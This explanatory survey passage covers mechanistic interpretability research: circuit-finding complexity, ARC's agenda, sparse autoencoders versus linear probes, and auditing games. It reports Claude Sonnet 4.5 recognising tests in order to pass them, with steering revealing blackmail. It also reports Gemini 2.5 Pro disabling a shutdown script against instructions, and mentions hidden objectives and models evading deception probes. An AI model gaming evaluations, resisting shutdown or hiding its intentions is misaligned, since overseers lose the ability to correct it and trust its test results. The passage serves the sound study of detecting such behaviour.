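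A computer can check any proposed circuit by running it, but 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) subsets to search. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones.

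| Question | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most u neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class believed to be harder |
| Would removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k neurons include at least one from every circuit that can produce the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time | Unknown |
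| What is one working circuit, and one neuron it can't do without? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

Covering all inputs is harder partly because a computer has to rule out a disagreement between the circuit and the model on every input, whereas it can check a circuit on one input with a single run.

Adolfi and colleagues found that finding a small circuit remains hard even when the network's depth or the circuit's size is limited. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size doesn't help either, under any of the five kinds of approximation they considered. They had more success with the narrower question of whether the output stays the same no matter which few neurons are removed from a chosen group. A group of ten neurons requires testing at most 1,024 subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

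The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which a computer can find with a simple search. The search deletes neurons from the network in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong once all the neurons are gone, so at some point a single deletion must break it. A computer can find that critical neuron among a million in about 20 checks by testing the halfway point, then repeating this on the half that contains the break. The resulting circuit works, but it may contain thousands of neurons it doesn't need.

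*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the difference with a toy network of six parts. Their outputs are x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR, so the repeated terms cancel and the result is x₂. Several circuits give this result:

- All six parts together are quasi-minimal, because removing the first part breaks the circuit. The sixth part does nothing.
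- The first three parts pass a stricter test, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Removing the second and third together does not.
- The second and fourth parts work as a pair, and neither works alone.
- The first part works by itself and is the smallest circuit.

In a network with 1,000 parts, the paper's fastest algorithm needs about ten checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Guaranteeing that no single part can be removed may take on the order of a million checks, and each check may require a lot of computation.

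Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic methods such as ACDC, which removes one connection at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look like good explanations even when they contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

These results concern the worst case. They imply that every fast algorithm would fail on some networks, but not that those include the networks people train. The situation is the same for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, yet existing programs often solve large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that people could translate the NP-complete circuit questions into satisfiability problems and try those programs.

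They also accept that training might give networks a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, citing circuits that turned out to be unfaithful, larger than necessary or dependent on the settings of the search. Those circuits were found with quick and fairly crude methods, so they are weaker evidence about what better methods could find. The theorems are a good reason not to expect one fast method that works on every network, but a weaker reason to doubt that people can explain the networks they actually have.

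### A network could hide its algorithm

The argument from obfuscation is based on indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. This means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code no longer reveals how. More precisely, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

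A neural network is a program, so someone could obfuscate it. If they did this to two networks that multiply numbers, one by repeated addition and the other with a lookup table, no practical analysis of the resulting weights could show which method each network used. ARC concludes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless against such a network in the worst case.

The argument shows that access to the weights does not guarantee an explanation, but not that ordinary training hides anything. Training rewards good outputs, and researchers have found recognisable algorithms in several trained networks, including the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The danger of hidden mechanisms is greater if a person, or a capable model with some influence over its own training, has a reason to conceal one.

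In response, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms, because the structure can be hard to find in the finished weights. ARC believes any method that has to withstand deliberate deception must do this. The approach would not help people who receive only a finished model. It also requires recognising structure as it appears, which ARC has no general way to do yet.

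### Without a trusted score, people have to do the checking

Developers can train networks with trillions of parameters because a computer scores every version, and the training algorithm uses the score to improve the next one. Nobody has an equally trusted score for explanations. If people have to judge each explanation, gradient descent and large teams of AI agents can produce explanations much faster than people can check them. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 500,000 hours, or 250 working years.

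ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes how a precise definition of an explanation, and a program that verifies one, would turn finding explanations into a search problem. A computer could then improve an explanation step by step, much as training improves a network. The search might still be too hard, but adding computation would at least be a sensible approach.

Researchers can grade explanations with automatic scores and AI judges, but both have known weaknesses, and a search for high scores will also find explanations that exploit them. AI labour can spare people from checking explanations only if they trust the score the AI is trying to raise.

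ARC's matching sampling principle provides a numerical test of this kind. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes a version of it as a practical intermediate target.

A numerical test can help people assess a claimed explanation. Paul Christiano announced his return to ARC as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). A reader responded with an AI-written summary of a private tool that supposedly explains ARC's 432-parameter network completely. According to the summary, the tool calculates an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, and sampling gives exactly the same figure. Outsiders can't evaluate the explanation without access to the tool, but they can question the exact match. A sampled accuracy usually differs slightly from the true one, so the tool might have classified the errors in one particular sample instead of predicting how often errors occur.

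Christiano expects language models to automate more and more of ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to lead that effort. For now, this means researchers using a lot of AI assistance. He also warns that AI systems' strategic and conceptual work may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, which would put more pressure on the people who review it.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first, which is close to the no-coincidence principle, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If a simulated billiard table sends more balls to one side than expected, people can eventually work out why, and he says that in essentially every case their analysis has come to roughly agree with the experiment. Neural networks look like exceptions because anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths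 problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano believes networks differ from billiard tables only in complexity, and says the first bet is very likely true.

His second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. For a neural network, explaining its behaviour should take an amount of computation comparable to training it. He puts the odds that this is true at less than 50-50. His main evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and then reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, and he hopes it can find the explanations too.

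One weakness of this evidence is that mathematicians worked on patterns people were able to notice, which may be easier to explain than whatever gradient descent produces. Also, if the computation needed for explanation grows even slightly faster than the computation needed for training, the gap can become large. For example, if training takes C operations and explaining the result takes C¹·¹, then explaining a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 400 times as much computation as training it. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up any method that scales worse than training.

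ARC's earlier post gives a more specific reason for hope. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a computer could search for both at once, adjusting the explanation a little whenever training adjusts the model. The post also gives a counterexample to this simple version of the argument. In the Game of Life, the rules that switch the cells of a grid on and off take perhaps 200 bits to state. Explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be longer than the rules.

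The post's answer is that such a pattern noticeably affects the grid only if it appears often enough. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, arise by chance from random cells, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them too. This makes the second bet plausible, but ARC presented it only as a conjecture with no known counterexample.

A former ARC researcher is more sceptical. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an algorithm with a limited budget has to decide which parts of a model to explain in detail. The author thinks that ARC can't explain anything interesting without solving this problem, but that it seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it.

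Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Beyond the two bets, those goals require ARC to handle real-world data and answer questions that sampling can't. If the project fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano says that if ARC succeeds, an explanation of a chess program should make it possible to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes deliberately played badly, the predicted chance of winning would be lower in those games. But a person could not learn the rules of chess from the explanation, or read in it that the program was deliberately playing badly.

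## Use in laboratories, and what researchers now aim for

ARC would accept an explanation that nobody can read, as long as it predicts a model's behaviour well. Other researchers have also stopped insisting on full understanding, but they use much simpler tools and apply them to today's models. They judge a method by how much better it does than the best simpler alternative on a task with a checkable answer, so they no longer need a trusted explanation to compare theirs with. For example, they can check whether a detector caught a harmful request without knowing how the model represents harm. One sceptic in the 2023 debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had already asked for such evidence, saying that a research approach should ideally have either a task on which its performance improves over time or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

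### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) applied this standard to sparse autoencoders by testing whether they help detect harmful requests. The simpler alternative was a linear probe, which scores each prompt by a weighted sum of the activations. The sparse autoencoder version uses the strengths of a few dictionary features instead of all the activations. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

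They used a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2. Some of the 4,046 training prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, which is wording designed to stop a model from refusing. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that had not appeared in training.

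The team measured the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar new ones, and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts well. About 20 features could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

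Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information that mattered mainly for generalising. The team also trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, and its performance was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also detect flaws like this. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly finding sparse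 autoencoders promising until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

After these results, Smith and colleagues' team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept the autoencoders as one tool among others.

### What the comparison counts against

Sam Marks, who has studied how to uncover hidden objectives in models, disputed the interpretation in an online exchange with the team. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce a better detector. In his view, the experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that idea could be false however good the features are. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use only its output, so he sees the probe's success as a sign that this task has little need for any kind of interpretability.

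A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a wide gap still suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concept, and that several other failed applications had contributed to the change of priorities. Marks has the better argument about what this single experiment can establish, but the reply is stronger as a practical point, because a method that many people hoped would make models easy to understand should have clear successes by now.

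*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the features more directly, by running autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can thus reproduce much of its input while dividing it into the wrong parts.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already know. Training a linear probe requires examples of the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Marks sees more value in an intermediate case, where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. One of his experiments used features to remove a classifier's accidental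 reliance on gender, without any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but he still expects features to help where no such shortcut exists.

### Searching for a planted objective

An auditing game tests whether people can discover a hidden fact about a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective, and other researchers tried to find out what it was. The first group had chosen the objective, so they could check the answer. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a test of whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model, and says sparse autoencoders have proved useful for extracting a hidden goal, among other things.

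However, the investigators also had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents from the fine-tuning. Some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. Marks has since acknowledged that semantic search, which looks for text by its meaning, was a good baseline. DeepMind's team still considers the work valuable but doubts that the same approach would succeed on a real hidden goal, which might leave no such documents.

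Someone who wins this game has learned a true and important fact about the model. In many circuit studies, researchers can't be sure of that much, because they have no known answer to check their conclusions against. But an investigator who finds a revealing document gets the same score as one who traces the objective through the network. Winning does not show which parts of the network are responsible for the objective, or whether the model has other objectives that nobody planted. A test of that kind of understanding would require investigators to predict, for example, which intervention removes the objective without changing the model's other behaviour.

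In more recent games, researchers often give the tools to an AI agent and measure how much better it does with them than without. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this measure but warns that the results can vary significantly with how developers trained the hidden behaviour into the model. It is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with those that arise naturally. If every model in a game has a planted objective, researchers can't measure false alarms, which would matter a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to delay a release.

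### An audit before a release

Interpretability has also helped researchers evaluate commercial models. In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and measured a rate of 0%. According to DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while it runs:

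new activations = old activations − strength × v

The steering vector represented the model's awareness that it was being tested, and the most effective version came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted this vector, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. DeepMind's researchers consider this a clear success for partial understanding, because the team knew little about how the model recognised tests. They also point out that sparse autoencoders did not work better than the simple vector.

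How to interpret the 8% depends on what the vector does. It may have removed the model's suspicion of being tested, as intended, or it may also have contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused the behaviour that the team measured. DeepMind's researchers mention the second possibility but don't think it happened. Prompts that the model already takes to be real could help distinguish the two explanations. The vector should change little on those prompts if it only removes awareness of a test, but should still have an effect if it promotes misbehaviour.

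It is also hard to tell whether steering has worked. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead to blackmail, so the absence of such remarks was not enough to identify the right vector. Researchers also could not choose the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, because they were trying to measure the amount of misbehaviour. The audit is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that 8% is the true rate, especially as DeepMind's researchers regard current alignment tests as highly contrived.

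In another investigation, DeepMind's team did not need to examine the model's internals. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They also read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some awareness of being tested, which they discussed briefly in the model's safety report.

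### The case for partial understanding

DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had abandoned near-complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It now favours pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial methods and judges them by their results on a task. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already described more modest hopes in an interview that July. In his summary of the interview, Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this means detecting 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of what the model is thinking about and relying on the other techniques for the remaining 19%.

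The team gives several reasons for the change. It was disappointed by progress towards complete explanations, including its own. Most existing techniques work poorly on long reasoning and on models that use tools over many steps. Self-repair still makes ablation results hard to interpret. Larger sparse autoencoders keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error, and the team sees no sign that the remaining error will go away. Meanwhile, models have begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how developers reward them.

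The researchers suspect that the main causes of a behaviour lie in legible structure within the network, and that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. They think interpretability has succeeded mostly with the legible structure, and they are willing to leave much of the rest unexplained.

The team starts from a safety goal and chooses a proxy task, a smaller problem that researchers can measure today. For example, to make progress on detecting deception in future models, they could try to detect when current models lie about having faked a test. They begin with prompting, reading the model's reasoning, linear probes and steering, and develop more complicated methods only if these fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to look for one after about two weeks.

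Their best argument is probably their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features. After six months, they had learned little about whether the features were a good way to understand a model, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned far more from a few comparisons on practical tasks.

A proxy task can also mislead. The team points out that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a forum post, objects more generally that competing with methods that ignore a model's internals favors whatever scores well, whether or not it leads to understanding. DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding itself. For example, if a single direction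 in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers can check this prediction without judging whether the explanation is satisfying.

### The case for near-complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the older goal. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, compares experiments on a model's behaviour to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and may suggest the wrong cause. A debugger lets a programmer inspect the running program and can reveal many mistaken assumptions at once. Inspecting a model in this way would be particularly useful when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if the model were hiding its intentions.

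Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works, rather than only that it has worked so far, have a better chance of noticing when a new model no longer meets the conditions the method depends on. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the concern, because the tests had seemed to work until the model became good at recognising them.

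Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with predictions based on an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he knows, so he recommends starting with weaker measures and gradually making them stricter. He cites OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers as evidence of progress. In these models, half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour about as complex as indirect object identification. But he acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in these models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

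Gao accepts that this approach can't scale directly to frontier models. He hopes that a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier. Neither side has conclusive evidence, since nobody has yet built a fully interpretable model even as capable as GPT-1.

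One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is coherent, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. The commenter considers this unattainable, and thinks that anyone who settles for a good but incomplete argument is already close to the pragmatic position. Another commenter replied that the difference still matters, because developers who use a simple signal of deception to improve a model may teach it to hide the signal. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the deception, and might be harder for the model to evade. This is a good reason to want more than a probe, but no one has yet demonstrated such a method.

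The pragmatic position has drawn the opposite criticism, that it plans too carefully. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and that researchers who ask how their work will have an impact within ten years may never make discoveries of that kind. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that kind of work most.

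Much of the disagreement is about time. DeepMind's researchers give particular weight to the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years. A defender of Gao's position considers a research direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who accepts both assessments of the research could choose between the approaches based only on how much time they expect to have.

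### A defence of the field and a departure from it

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers people who think the field can't succeed or doesn't matter. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He adds that biologists have not given up, so AI researchers shouldn't either. Researchers have better access to a network than biologists have to a brain, because they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But nobody designed the mechanisms that training produced, so having built the network helps less than it might seem.

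Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has never improved AI systems. He says that the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of another type of language model, and that careful study of how transformers represent word order helped make very long inputs possible. Some of his examples involve informal analysis that many people would not call interpretability. The examples show that studying a model's internals can help improve AI systems even if no one can explain the whole model.

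Potts concedes much more on safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became public later, is a partial answer, though it relied on steering rather than a mechanistic explanation. If he were responsible for assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for the time when those tests begin to fail.

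Daniel Tan left circuit research at the end of 2024 and explained his decision in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He had become convinced that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features would let people understand language models from end to end, and had built a tool to display them. He then tried to extend the method by looking for circuits behind refusals in a small Gemma model, but found little of interest. He concluded that models are messy inside in ways nobody can explain simply. He thought the indirect-object circuit was still the most interesting one in any language model, and that researchers would have mapped many circuits in models with 7 billion parameters if the approach worked well.

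Tan acknowledges the limits of his evidence. He had spent six months on the work, describes his findings as not very good, and blames his motivation and a lack of mentorship as well as the field. He also wrote before Anthropic published its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which weaken his complaint that researchers had found nothing more interesting. The graphs do less to address his main concern about whether knowledge of low-level mechanisms will ever explain a model's goals and beliefs.

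The doubts of Nanda, Shlegeris, Hendrycks and Tan deserve to be taken seriously because most of the four have done this research. But a handful of public statements can't show how common such doubts are, and the statements are not fully independent. Tan, for example, trained in a programme that Nanda ran.

### When a useful tool passes for an explanation

A tool's success can make an assumed explanation of how it works seem true. The linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but Smith and colleagues do not conclude that Gemma has a concept of harmful intent that the probe detects. They suggest that the probe may combine a great many concepts that happen to separate the two kinds of prompt.

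The difference would matter if someone used the probe in a new setting, such as on the actions of a model that browses the web. There is some reason to expect the probe to work there if it reads the model's own judgement of harm, but it could fail without warning if it relies on a mixture of clues from chat prompts. The test on unfamiliar prompts reduces this worry for other chat prompts but provides little evidence about more distant uses. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

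DeepMind's team recommends stating results in terms of what the model does. They consider "steering with this vector, made from prompts about evaluation, increases blackmail" better evidence than "this feature matters causally and seems to represent awareness of evaluation". Another laboratory could check the first statement by repeating the experiment. The second adds an interpretation that researchers would need further tests to confirm.
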